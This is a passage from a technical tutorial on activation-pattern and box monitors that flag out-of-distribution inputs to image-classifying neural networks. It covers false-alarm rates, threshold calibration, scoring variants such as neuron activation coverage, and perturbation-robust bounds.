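| Number of clusters per class | use fewer (raise the threshold τ) | vectors in the gaps between groups |
| Number of watched neurons | watch fewer | any value of the neurons left out |

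More training data also enlarges the region, but only where inputs of the known class occur. The four controls add vectors that no training input has produced, so they can also let in novel inputs.

### How false alarms grow with the number of neurons

If a neuron has n recorded values for a class and a new value comes from the same source, each of these n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest. The new value is therefore the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), and the smallest with the same probability. It cannot be both, so it falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 0.04% for 5,000 recorded values.

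A box monitor warns if any neuron is out of range. If the d neurons vary independently, all of them stay in range with probability (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d, so the false-alarm rate is 1 − (1 − 2/(n + 1))^d. The table compares this formula with the earlier bound of 2d/(n + 1), which holds whether or not the neurons are independent. The last column applies to ReLU neurons whose recorded minimum is zero.

| Recorded vectors n | Neurons d | Independent neurons | Bound without independence | Independent neurons, all minima zero |
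|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 40 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 512 | 18.5% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 40 | 55% | 79% | 33% |

A ReLU neuron's output cannot be negative, so if its recorded minimum is zero, a new value can fall outside the range only by exceeding the maximum. This halves the probability that it falls outside, to 1/(n + 1).

Neurons in a real layer are rarely independent. If all 40 rose and fell together, they would leave their ranges together, and the rate with 100 vectors would be 2%, the same as for a single neuron. If the extreme values of different neurons come from different inputs, the rate can exceed the 55% for independent neurons, up to the bound of 79%. The rate could therefore lie anywhere from 2% to 79% with 100 vectors, but with 5,000 vectors and 40 neurons it must lie between 0.04% and 1.6%.

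Like the earlier bound, the calculation assumes that training images and new images are interchangeable. The traffic-sign network of Cheng and colleagues was correct on 99.98% of its training images and 96.73% of its validation images, so its behavior clearly differed between the two groups. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a monitor need not be built from the network's own training data. Using images the network has never seen would make the assumption more plausible, but would leave fewer images for training.

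A box over a wide layer needs a lot of data. Keeping the bound at 1% takes about 8,000 vectors for 40 neurons and more than 100,000 for 512. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, and ImageNet-1K has about 1,200.

Clustering makes the shortage of data worse. If engineers split 5,000 vectors into 50 clusters of 100, the false-alarm rate for 40 independent neurons rises from 1.6% to 55%. The true rate would be somewhat lower, because a vector that falls outside its own cluster's box may still fall inside a neighbouring one.

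These rates are averages over many possible training sets, and a particular box can do worse. A theorem from scenario optimisation, which studies solutions computed from a finite sample of conditions, covers this case. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, a 2019 paper on power systems, explains it with two terms. The violation probability V is the chance that a new sample breaks the solution, and a support constraint is a sample whose removal would change the solution. If the solution has D adjustable numbers, at most D samples can be support constraints. In its standard form, the theorem bounds the probability that V exceeds a chosen risk ε:

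P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed over i from 0 to D − 1

For a box over d neurons, the adjustable numbers are the 2d bounds, and V is the false-alarm rate. With 5,000 vectors and 40 neurons, the theorem gives 95% confidence that this particular box's false-alarm rate is below about 1.9%. The bound on the average rate is 1.6%.

### Counting accepted patterns

For on-off patterns, engineers can count exactly how many strings a given tolerance adds. With γ = 2, the monitor accepts 821 strings for each recorded 40-bit pattern, including the pattern itself. That is less than one in a billion of the 2^40 possible strings. The number rises to 10,701 for γ = 3 and 102,091 for γ = 4.

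Each MNIST digit has about 6,000 training images. Even if each image had a different pattern and no neighbourhoods overlapped, the region would contain at most 55% of all strings at γ = 8. It could contain all of them only at γ = 9 or higher.

The same tolerance accepts a much larger share of the possible patterns when the monitor watches fewer neurons. The stop-sign monitor watched 21 neurons, which have about 2.1 million possible patterns, and γ = 3 accepts 1,562 patterns for each recorded one. For a traffic sign with the average of 912 training images, the monitor could therefore accept up to 68% of all possible patterns.

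A fixed γ is stricter in wider layers. Suppose a slight change in lighting flips each bit with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. With 40 neurons, at most two bits flip in 95% of cases, so a monitor with γ = 2 still accepts the image. With 160 neurons, that happens in only 38% of cases. Engineers who widen the watched layer therefore have to raise γ too.

Counting strings shows how large the region is, but not how often novel inputs fall in it. Known and novel images each produce only a small subset of the possible patterns, and the two subsets may overlap.

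### Raising γ on held-out data

Engineers therefore need data to set the tolerance. Cheng and colleagues use a validation set of labelled images that the network was not trained on and that should resemble those it will process in operation. They start with γ = 0 and raise it step by step until an image that triggers a warning is also likely to be misclassified. They considered γ = 0 too fine for the stop sign because the monitor flagged about a third of the images, although the network made few errors.

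This criterion depends only on the warnings the monitor gives, not on the errors it misses, although the MNIST monitor lost most of its detections at a higher γ. The 2018 paper does not specify how likely an error must be before the search stops.

A clearer rule would be to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and choose the smallest γ that meets it. In the MNIST experiment, the monitor warned about 6.9% of the correctly classified images at γ = 0, 1.6% at γ = 1 and 0.4% at γ = 2. With a limit of 2%, the rule would select γ = 1, at which the monitor catches 44 of the 119 errors. With a limit of 1%, it would select γ = 2, at which the monitor catches 19.

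The false-alarm rule is also easier to apply when the network is accurate. A validation set of 10,000 digits then contains thousands of correctly classified images but only about a hundred errors, so it gives a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate than of the share of warnings that are right.

### Enlarging boxes on held-out data

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false alarms by how far the vector lies outside the box. A vector just outside the border suggests that the box is too tight, which is a reason to enlarge it. A vector far outside means that the network processed an ordinary input in a way it never did on the training data, so the remedy is more training data. Enlarging the box to include that vector would also take in a lot of empty space.

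To measure how far outside a vector lies, they calculate the smallest enlargement that would include it. Let c_i be the middle of the range of neuron i and h_i half its width. If all ranges grow by the same factor, a vector v outside the box needs the factor

γ = max over i of |v_i − c_i| / h_i − 1

Here γ is the relative increase in the box's size, not a Hamming distance. For example, a box might span 0 to 0.04 for one neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for another, and the network might assign two vectors to that box's class. The ordinary vector (0.010, 0.435) lies outside the box only because of the second neuron, and including it requires γ = 0.105/0.06 − 1 = 0.75. Including the novel vector (0.304, 0.498) requires γ = 0.284/0.02 − 1 = 13.2, because of the first neuron. Any enlargement between 75% and 1,320% would remove the false alarm and still catch the novel input.

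In 2020, Henzinger and colleagues calculated this factor for MNIST images, using a network trained on five digits and treating the other five as novel inputs. They plotted the monitor's results for increasing factors. Enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false alarms, and they recommended this value because further enlargement could only lose detections.

They appear to have chosen the factor from the test images, so its false-alarm rate of zero is not an independent result. The bias is probably small, though, because the factor is the largest that any of roughly 5,000 ordinary images needed. The chance that a new image from the same source would need a larger one is only about 1 in 5,000.

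The same reasoning works for any chosen false-alarm rate α:

1. Build the boxes from the training data.
2. Calculate the factor that each of m held-out images from the known classes needs, counting 0 for an image already inside a box.
3. Sort the factors in ascending order and enlarge the boxes by the factor at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up.

With 999 held-out images and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest factor. The probability that a new image needs a larger factor is at most 1%, however many neurons the monitor watches and however they depend on each other. Setting a rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-out images.

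In wide layers, the guarantee still requires a large increase in volume. Enlarging a box over 40 neurons by 9% in each dimension multiplies its volume by about 31, and the 10% used for the 84-neuron traffic-sign layer multiplies it by about 3,000. In a ReLU layer, part of the added volume is harmless because it lies below zero, and ReLU activations are never negative.

Relative enlargement also fails for a neuron that had the same value on every training image, because its interval has zero width and any percentage of zero is zero. The bounds for such neurons have to move by a fixed amount instead.

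A monitor that watches several layers needs a further adjustment, because each layer adds its own false alarms. If four layers each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and any of them can trigger a warning, the overall rate can reach 4%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) describes a way to control the overall rate for K statistics, which could be the factors from K layers. The method calculates a p-value for each statistic, roughly the share of held-out inputs whose result is at least as unusual as the new input's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for some i, the i-th p-value is at most α·i / (C·K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).

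The sum in C keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit no matter how the statistics depend on each other, which matters here because each layer is computed from the one before. The term ε does the same for the particular held-out set the engineers drew. A smaller ε lets the detector flag more inputs but requires a larger held-out set.

With four layers, α = 1% and ε = 0.1, a single layer can trigger a warning on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.11%. If all four layers have low p-values, 0.44% is enough for each. The smallest possible p-value with m held-out images is 1/(m + 1), so a single layer needs at least about 900 of them to trigger a warning.

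### Number and shape of clusters

The number of clusters is harder to calibrate because it changes the shape of the accepted region as well as its size. Wu and colleagues tested twelve values of the threshold τ between 0.01 and 1 on MNIST. At the output layer, the monitor correctly accepted fewer digits only when τ was very small, in most cases below 0.1. The monitor could therefore use much finer boxes with almost no increase in false alarms.

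They recommend choosing τ separately for each class, which gave a higher F1 score in their tests than using one value for all classes. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unknown inputs caught. The unknown inputs in these tests were pictures of clothing, and the best τ may be different for other objects.

The researchers shorten the search for τ by measuring how much of the class's overall box the smaller boxes cover. This share hardly changes when τ is close to 0 or 1, so a binary search can find the interval in between where it does change. If lowering τ further catches more unknown inputs but also rejects more ordinary ones, the two groups overlap at that layer. In that case, the researchers advise checking whether boxes are the right shape and whether the network separates its classes well enough.

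In 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. They varied the number of clusters and the linkage rule, which defines how close two clusters are, and plotted the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Linkage | Distance between two clusters | Effect of more clusters on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
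| Single | between their nearest members | almost none |
| Average | average over all pairs of members | usually between the other two |
| Complete | between their farthest members | rises on CIFAR-10, falls slightly on near inputs for CIFAR-100 |

Complete linkage gave the best results on far inputs, and k-means did worse than complete linkage. The differences on near inputs were smaller.

Single linkage hardly benefits from more clusters because it tends to form long chains. For example, if the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1), (2.1, 2.1) and (3.3, 3.3) are divided into two clusters, single linkage joins the first three, since each is close to the next, and leaves the last one alone. The box around the first three has an area of 4.41, and the other box accepts only a single point. Complete linkage makes two pairs, whose boxes have a total area of 2.44 and can both accept new vectors.

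More clusters probably reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-100 because its classes are small, so each box is built from few images. By the formula above, an ordinary value falls outside a range based on 23 images, the default cluster size on CIFAR-100, about one time in 12. With the 71 images per cluster on CIFAR-10, this happens about one time in 36.

The default setup for both datasets bounds 3,584 values per image. An ordinary CIFAR-100 image could therefore violate about 300 bounds of its own cluster's box, and a CIFAR-10 image about 100. A foreign image has to violate clearly more bounds than that to be distinguishable. The detector counts violations because a monitor that warned at the first one would reject almost every image under these settings.

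Yahiaoui and colleagues did not tune the detector on the benchmark's validation data because performance varied little with most settings. This reason is convincing for the number of clusters, but less so for the choice of layers, which changed the AUROC on far inputs for CIFAR-100 by more than six percentage points. A deployed monitor would also need held-out data to set its threshold, which the benchmark avoids because AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold.

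### When the inputs change

A false-alarm rate set on held-out data applies only to inputs from the same source. Cheng and colleagues state that, in their own results, the share of warnings that point to real errors carries over from validation to operation only if the input distribution does not shift. They object to probabilistic claims on the grounds that road data will differ from any test set. That objection therefore also applies to their choice of γ, which relies on a validation set.

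Even a moderate shift can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose 40 independent neurons each have values that follow a bell curve, and 5,000 training images set the bounds. A new camera then raises every neuron's average by one standard deviation. The probability that a given neuron is out of range rises from 0.04% to about 0.55%, because its upper bound is now much closer to the average. The false-alarm rate rises from 1.6% to about 20%, although the objects in the pictures have not changed.

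A shift can also lower the monitor's warning rate. Darkness or a dirty lens may weaken the activations so that they fall well inside the boxes, while the network makes more errors. A low warning rate after deployment is therefore not evidence that the inputs still resemble the training data.

The overall warning rate can change with the mix of classes, even if each class looks the same as before. If the monitor warns about 0.5% of ordinary cars and 5% of ordinary bicycles, its overall rate is about 1% when a tenth of the objects are bicycles and 2.75% when half are. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate tolerance for each class, provided they have enough held-out images of every class.

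Engineers can reset the false-alarm rate using held-out images of the known classes taken under the new conditions. These images contain no novel objects, so engineers cannot use them to measure the detection rate for such objects. If they add some, they can measure how often the monitor catches those objects, but not how often it will catch others.

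## Scores in place of a yes-or-no answer

A box monitor gives the same warning for a vector just outside the box as for one far away. Yahiaoui and colleagues bound 3,584 values per CIFAR image, so an image that narrowly violates one bound would draw the same warning as one that violates 2,000. With a score, engineers can tell these cases apart, decide which warnings to look at first, and make the monitor stricter or more lenient without building new boxes.

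Scores also make comparisons between detectors fairer. A yes-or-no monitor has one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, while AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs across all thresholds. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. If its answers are treated as scores of 1 and 0, with ties counted as half, its AUROC is (1 + 0.8 − 0.1)/2 = 85%. A scoring detector might have the same two rates at one threshold, but also catch 60% with 2% false alarms at a stricter threshold and 95% with 30% false alarms at a looser one. Its AUROC is about 92%, although the two detectors perform equally at the only operating point they share. The yes-or-no monitor usually has no FPR95 because it has no threshold to adjust.

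Researchers can also compare the two kinds of monitor at a single false-alarm rate. In *Gaussian-Based Runtime Detection of Out-of-distribution Inputs for Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021) adjusted the threshold of their scoring monitor in each experiment until it raised about as many false alarms as the box monitor, then compared detection rates. This comparison is fair, but the result may not hold at other false-alarm rates.

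### Distance from the cluster centre

Lukina and colleagues kept the clusters of the 2020 box monitor but replaced the box test with a distance. For a cluster with centre c, whose box has radius r_i (half its width) for neuron i, the distance of a vector p is

d(p) = max over i of |p_i − c_i| / r_i

If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. The calculation takes one pass through the neurons for each cluster. Dividing by the radius puts neurons with wide and narrow ranges on the same scale. The researchers had found ordinary Euclidean distance unsuitable for networks whose neurons differ in scale.

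If c is the middle of the box, the distance is at most 1 inside the box and greater than 1 outside. The distance is then one plus the enlargement factor used to calibrate boxes, so a distance of 1.5 means the box would have to grow by 50% to include the vector. The monitor starts with a threshold of 1 for every class and can raise it during use.

However, the centre of a k-means cluster is the average of its vectors, which may not be the middle of the box. Suppose a neuron's recorded values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.2 and half the range is 0.5, so the value 1 has a distance of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A monitor with a threshold of 1 would warn about one of its own training inputs. Using the middle of the box as the centre avoids this.

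In the experiments with a human labeller, 81% of this monitor's warnings on MNIST were correct, compared with 60% for the box monitor, and it outperformed the box monitor on four of the five datasets. The two monitors differed both in the use of a distance and in the adjustment of thresholds during use. In the researchers' own tests on MNIST, this adjustment improved the result, as did rotating the activations onto their principal components.

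### Counting and measuring violations

The maximum depends on a single neuron, so one erratic neuron can determine the whole score. Yahiaoui and colleagues add up violations over all monitored values instead. For a box with bounds L_i and U_i, they define two scores:

- exceedance count = the number of values i for which v_i < L_i or v_i > U_i
- exceedance distance = the sum, over the same values, of how far v_i lies beyond the bound it violates

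As before, the monitor takes the smallest result among the boxes of the predicted class. Both scores are 0 if the vector lies inside at least one of these boxes.

A box with centre (0.30, 0.50) and radii (0.10, 0.20) covers values from 0.20 to 0.40 for the first neuron and from 0.30 to 0.70 for the second. The vector (0.45, 0.60) deviates from the centre by 0.15 and 0.10, or 1.5 and 0.5 radii, so its normalised distance is 1.5, the larger of the two. Only the first neuron is out of range, by 0.05. The table compares this vector with three others.

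| Vector | Normalised distance | Exceedance count | Exceedance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.60) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| (0.30, 0.80) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.10 |
| (0.41, 0.72) | 1.1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| (0.35, 0.45) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The third vector has the highest count but the lowest non-zero exceedance distance, because it misses two bounds by small amounts. The normalised distance also ranks vectors inside the box, where the other two scores are constant.

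The accepted region also grows differently under each score. To accept (0.45, 0.60), a monitor that uses the normalised distance has to enlarge the box by 50% in both dimensions, which raises its area from 0.08 to 0.18. With the exceedance distance, the region grows by a margin of 0.05 with bevelled corners, to an area of 0.145. With the count, the threshold has to rise to 1, and the monitor then accepts any vector with a single violation, even (50, 0.60), so it protects poorly against an input that drives one neuron to an extreme value.

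The exceedance distance adds up values that may differ in scale. In a layer of 512 channels, a typical normalised minimum or maximum is about 0.04, whereas the share of active positions can be anywhere from 0 to 1. One violation in a share could therefore outweigh many violations in the minima and maxima.

The paper describes the exceedance distance as typically slightly stronger than the count when the monitor checks only the predicted class. Its AUROC figures for ResNets don't support this, since the count scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Most of the differences were below one percentage point.

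### Weighting over classes

A monitor that checks only the predicted class depends on the network having chosen a sensible class. When the network hesitates between several, Yahiaoui and colleagues calculate the score A(x, k) of input x for every class k and weight it by the softmax score p_k:

aggregate score = Σ p_k · A(x, k), summed over all classes

Weighting each class's anomaly score by its softmax score and summing the results gives the expected anomaly score, if the softmax scores are read as the probabilities that each class is the true one. Suppose three classes have softmax scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and exceedance counts of 4, 10 and 30. The aggregate is 2.68 + 2.40 + 2.70 = 7.78, compared with 4 for the predicted class alone. About a third of the total comes from the class with a softmax score of only 0.09.

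Aggregation made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but helped when there were many classes. On ImageNet-1K, it raised the AUROC of the count from 91.83% to 95.11% for far inputs and from 75.54% to 78.60% for near ones. The researchers attribute the gain to greater confusion between classes. The aggregate also tends to rise when the softmax score is low, because an input with no clear class collects violations from several classes. Part of the gain may therefore come from the softmax score rather than the boxes.

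### Neuron activation coverage

Boxes record only the ends of each neuron's range. If a neuron's training values lie near 0 or near 1, a box also accepts 0.5. Neuron activation coverage, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead records how often the training data produced values in each part of the range. The idea comes from software testing, where code that tests rarely run is more likely to contain undiscovered bugs.

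The method works as follows:

1. Compute how far the softmax scores p are from u, which gives every class the same probability. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D = Σ u_c · log(u_c / p_c), summed over the classes c.
2. Multiply the value z_i of each neuron by the derivative ∂D/∂z_i. The product is large if the neuron is strongly active, influences the output and the network is confident.
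3. Convert the product to a state between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + e^(−αx)), where x is the product and α sets the steepness.
4. For each neuron, divide the range of states into M bins and count how many training images fall into each.
5. For a new input, look up the number of training images O in the bin of each neuron's state. The neuron's coverage is O/O*, capped at 1, where O* is the number of images that counts as full coverage.
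6. Average the coverage over the neurons of a layer, add the averages of all watched layers, and warn if the total is below a threshold.

A high score here means that an input is familiar, the reverse of the scores above.

Suppose a network with three classes has softmax scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The derivative of D with respect to each output is p − u, or 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. A neuron in the last hidden layer has a value of 0.02 and weights of 1, 0.2 and −0.5 to the three outputs. The derivative of D with respect to this neuron is 0.33·1 − 0.09·0.2 + 0.24·0.5, or about 0.44. Multiplying by the neuron's value gives 0.0087, and with α = 100 the state is 0.705. If 30 training images fall into the same bin and O* is 50, the neuron's coverage is 30/50, or 0.6.

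If all classes have the same softmax score, p − u is zero and every neuron gets a state of 0.5, the same as an inactive neuron. The monitor may therefore score such an input as similar to the training images if many neurons were inactive on those images.

Coverage excludes gaps within a neuron's range but not the empty corners of a box, because it treats each neuron separately. Its record also pools all classes, so unlike monitors with one region per class, coverage can't reject an input whose neuron states are normal only for a class other than the predicted one.

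### Results and tuning of coverage

In 2023 Liu and colleagues reported better average results on far inputs than 21 earlier detectors. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal inputs, their method accepted 18.31% of foreign inputs on CIFAR-10 and 40.14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.27% and 50.74% for the runner-up. Despite these averages, it did much worse than a variant of the Mahalanobis method on photographs of places with a CIFAR-100 classifier, with an AUROC of 73.05% against 83.40%.

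The results also depend on the settings. With only the last stage of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 93.21% at a steepness of α = 100, but 85.48% at α = 1 and 54.69% at α = 1,000, which is little better than chance. The best steepness varies greatly even within one network. The researchers chose values from 0.01 to 3,000 for the four stages of a ResNet-50, selecting from roughly a hundred combinations of steepness, bin count and O* for each stage.

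They chose these settings using validation images that included foreign ones, as the OpenOOD benchmark allows. For ImageNet, the foreign validation images came from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that collection was one of the three test sets. The result on that test set therefore doesn't show how well the method works on images from an unfamiliar source.

Later comparisons also depend on detector settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) points out that detectors' default settings usually suit one standard way of training the network, which can bias comparisons between networks trained differently. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), which tests detectors on images with coloured ink marks, found that some settings reversed its main trend. But it used only one setting for neuron activation coverage, with α = 3 and a single layer, so its figures may understate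 how well the method performs.

*Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) extends coverage to regression, where a network predicts a number. It compares coverage with ten networks trained on resampled data and with MC dropout, which repeats a prediction while switching off random neurons. Coverage was best at identifying foreign inputs in six of ten experiments. The researchers made these inputs by shifting the data by about four standard deviations, and they tuned the settings on inputs made in the same way, so the test is fairly easy and favours coverage.

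Computing coverage requires a backward pass through part of the network to obtain the derivatives. On the ImageNet benchmark, Liu and colleagues measured a total inference time of 40 seconds using one stage of a ResNet-50 and 70 seconds using three. Building the record took under eight seconds because it used only 1,000 training images.

### Ranges based on the average

The 2021 monitor of Hashemi and colleagues is simpler. For each class and neuron, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training values and accepts values from μ − kσ to μ + kσ. With k = 2, this range contains about 95% of the training values if they follow a bell curve. In histograms, a bell curve fit the values of some neurons well and others only roughly.

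Such ranges are less sensitive to outliers than boxes. If a neuron has the value 1 on 99 training images and 10 on one, the box extends to 10, but the range with k = 2 ends at about 2.9 and excludes the image with the value 10.

Requiring every neuron to be in range would cause too many false warnings. If the activations of 40 neurons were independent and normally distributed, all 40 would be in range for only about 16% of ordinary inputs. The monitor therefore counts the neurons in range and warns if there are too few. If it tolerated up to five neurons out of range, it would accept about 99% of ordinary inputs under the same assumptions.

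Using the withheld-class experiments of the 2020 box paper, the researchers found detection rates mostly comparable to or better than those of the boxes, and clearly better on CIFAR-10. The meaning of the matched false-alarm rates is unclear, because the paper defines them as the share of warnings that were wrong but also calls them type-1 errors, which usually means the share of ordinary inputs that draw a warning. The paper also notes that both monitors sometimes missed many unknown inputs or raised many false alarms, which is a problem for industrial use.

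Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) later gave each of the boxes' clusters its own set of these ranges. They set the threshold so that 10% of correctly classified inputs raise a false alarm.

### Fitting a threshold without losing the guarantee

Every score needs a threshold before it can trigger a warning. Engineers can choose it using held-out images of the known classes, just as they can choose the enlargement factor for boxes. The 2021 paper on Gaussian ranges suggests choosing the threshold with substitute data, such as noise or adversarial images (images altered to mislead a network). But a threshold that works for noise may be too lenient to flag an unknown object such as a scooter.

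The threshold also determines whether the monitor still accepts every input used to build it.

| Score | Thresholds that accept every recorded input |
|---|---|
| Exceedance count or distance for the predicted class | 0 or higher |
| Normalised distance from the middle of the box | 1 or higher |
| Aggregate over classes | the highest score of any recorded input, or higher |
| Votes of Gaussian ranges | the fewest votes of any recorded input, or fewer |
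| Neuron activation coverage | the lowest coverage of any recorded input, or lower |

The guarantee holds automatically for exceedance scores. A recorded input that the network classified correctly always scores 0, so the monitor never rejects it, whatever threshold is chosen from held-out images. A warning still means that the vector lies outside every box of the predicted class.

The aggregate loses this property, because softmax gives every class a probability above zero. Suppose a recorded image lies inside a box of its own class, which has a softmax score of 0.9, and two other classes have scores of 0.05 each and counts of 200 and 300. Its aggregate is 0.05 × 200 + 0.05 × 300 = 25. A foreign image that violates 20 bounds of its predicted class has an aggregate of only about 20 if the network is almost certain of that class. Engineers could restore the guarantee by accepting every input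 with a count of 0 for its predicted class and using the aggregate only for the remaining inputs.

With Gaussian votes or coverage, a monitor that never warns about a training image needs a threshold that accepts even the most unusual one, which may make it too lenient to detect much. With O* = 50, a recorded image is guaranteed only 2% coverage per neuron, since it may be the only image in its bin. If engineers use held-out images to choose a stricter threshold, the monitor may warn about inputs it has recorded, so a warning no longer proves that the activations are new.

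## Small perturbations and adversarial inputs

In work published in 2020, Cheng ran activation monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints for a vehicle from camera images. Tiny changes in daylight could trigger warnings even when the vehicle was on its usual track. Enlarging the accepted region with validation images did not remove all of these false alarms, because a finite set of images captures only some such random variations. He considered a false-alarm rate of about 1% too high for automated driving.

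His remedy is to compute in advance how far any sufficiently small change could move the activation vector of each training image. The accepted region must then include every vector such changes can produce.

### Bounds instead of recorded vectors

The construction needs a tolerance Δ and a layer p, which comes before the watched layer. If p is the input itself, Δ is the largest change allowed in any pixel value. For each training image, the construction then proceeds as follows:

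1. Compute the image's activation vector at layer p.
2. Consider every vector whose entries each differ from this one by at most Δ.
3. For each watched neuron j, compute bounds l_j and u_j that enclose its value for all of these vectors.
4. Add the bounds to the abstraction in place of the single recorded value.

The bounds may be wider than necessary but are never too narrow. Engineers compute them before the network goes into operation, so they don't slow the runtime checks.

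In the box version, the lower bound for neuron j is the smallest l_j over all training images, and the upper bound is the largest u_j. In the earlier network, v1 = ReLU(−0.2·x1 + 0.8·x2) and v2 = ReLU(0.3·x1 + 0.6·x2). If each input changes by up to Δ = 0.06, the sum inside v1 changes by at most 0.2·0.06 + 0.8·0.06 = 0.06, and the sum inside v2 by at most 0.054.

| Class | v1, plain box | v1, robust box | v2, plain box | v2, robust box |
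|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.216 to 0.444 |
| B | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.24 to 0.58 | 0.45 to 0.51 | 0.396 to 0.564 |

The ordinary input with the vector (0.010, 0.435), which caused a false alarm in the plain box for A, now lies inside. The novel input with the vector (0.304, 0.498), which the network also assigned to A, still causes a warning.

The robust construction gives each neuron its own margin, which is wider for neurons that react more strongly to small changes. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues uses a constant margin instead.

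### Undecided bits

In the on-off version, a neuron's bit is 1 if the lower bound l_j is above the neuron's threshold and 0 if the upper bound u_j is at or below it. If the threshold lies between the bounds, a small change could flip the bit, so the monitor stores a dash, which means it accepts either value.

Cheng also extended the record to two bits per neuron. Three thresholds divide the possible values into four intervals, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest. If a neuron's bounds overlap several intervals, the monitor records all of their codes. The table shows an invented training image and four neurons, read before the activation function. The on-off threshold is 0, and the two-bit thresholds are −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

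| Neuron | Recorded value | Bounds | On-off bit | Two-bit codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 | – | 01, 10 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 | – | 00, 01, 10 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.8 to −0.6 | 0 | 00 |

The on-off monitor stores 1––0, which covers four of the 16 possible patterns. The two-bit monitor stores 1 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 of 256 possible strings, so it remains much more selective. Without the tolerance, each monitor would store one string.

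A decision diagram skips undecided bits, so the dashes that mark them for a single image take up little space, but the combined diagram for thousands of images can still become large.

A Hamming tolerance of γ = 2 allows any one or two bits to flip, including those of neurons far from their thresholds. Dashes allow only the unstable bits to flip, but in any combination. If 20 of a layer's 40 bits are dashes, one image adds about a million patterns, compared with 821 for γ = 2.

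A monitor with two bits per neuron can reproduce a box monitor or an on-off monitor. If the upper two of its three thresholds are the neuron's lowest and highest recorded values, the code 10 means the neuron is within its recorded range, as in a box. If the outer thresholds are minus and plus infinity, only the middle one matters, as in an on-off monitor.

With two bits per neuron, a decision diagram with a practical limit of about 200 variables can cover only about 100 neurons. Cheng and colleagues point out that Hamming distance also no longer reflects how far apart the intervals are. The codes 01 and 10 stand for neighbouring intervals but differ in two bits, while 00 and 10 differ in one bit although an interval lies between them. The later search for empty corners avoids this problem by using the codes 000, 001, 011 and 111, which need three bits for four intervals.

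### Why inputs near the training data never cause a warning

Cheng states a lemma that if a robust monitor warns about an input x, then for every training input, the value of at least one neuron in layer p differs by more than Δ from its value on x.

To prove it, suppose that such a t exists. The vector of x at layer p is then one of the vectors that step 2 considered for t. Because x and t pass through the same remaining layers, the value v_j of every watched neuron for x lies between the bounds l_j and u_j computed for t. It remains to check that each version of the monitor accepts such a vector:

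- The box reaches at least from l_j to u_j for every neuron, so it contains v_j.
- If the stored bit is 1, then v_j ≥ l_j is above the threshold and the new bit is also 1. If it is 0, then v_j ≤ u_j is not above the threshold and the new bit is also 0. A dash accepts both.
- With two bits, v_j lies in an interval that the bounds overlap, so its code is on the stored list.

The monitor therefore accepts x, which contradicts the warning. With Δ = 0, the lemma reduces to the original guarantee that recorded inputs never cause a warning.

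Cheng stated the lemma for a monitor with a single region, which suits a network that outputs waypoints instead of classes. With one region per class, the proof works only if the network assigns x to the same class as t. Otherwise the monitor checks x against the region of another class and may raise a warning.

A tolerance at the input is easy to interpret because engineers can measure how much a change in lighting alters the pixels. Setting the tolerance at a later layer p gives tighter bounds, because the bounds pass through fewer layers, but there is no simple way to translate that tolerance into a change in lighting.

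### How the bounds grow from layer to layer

Bound propagation computes the bounds by passing a whole set of vectors through the network. At each layer, it encloses all possible outputs in a simple shape, which becomes the input to the next layer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines this procedure formally. Cheng lists boxes, zonotopes and star sets as possible shapes and uses boxes in his implementation.

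Boxes are fast to compute but don't record how neurons depend on each other. Suppose x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [0.3, 0.5]. One layer computes a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, and the next computes a − b. The first layer's intervals are [0.7, 1.1] for a and [−0.1, 0.3] for b, so the interval for a − b is [0.7 − 0.3, 1.1 + 0.1] = [0.4, 1.2]. But a − b equals 2·x2, so its true range is [0.6, 1.0], which is half as wide. The lower end of 0.4 is unreachable because x1 would have to be 0.4 in a and 0.6 in b.

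A zonotope avoids this mistake by writing both inputs in terms of shared variables e1 and e2, which range from −1 to 1:

- x1 = 0.5 + 0.1·e1 and x2 = 0.4 + 0.1·e2
- a = 0.9 + 0.1·e1 + 0.1·e2
- b = 0.1 + 0.1·e1 − 0.1·e2
- a − b = 0.8 + 0.2·e2

The terms with e1 cancel, and the result is the true range of [0.6, 1.0].

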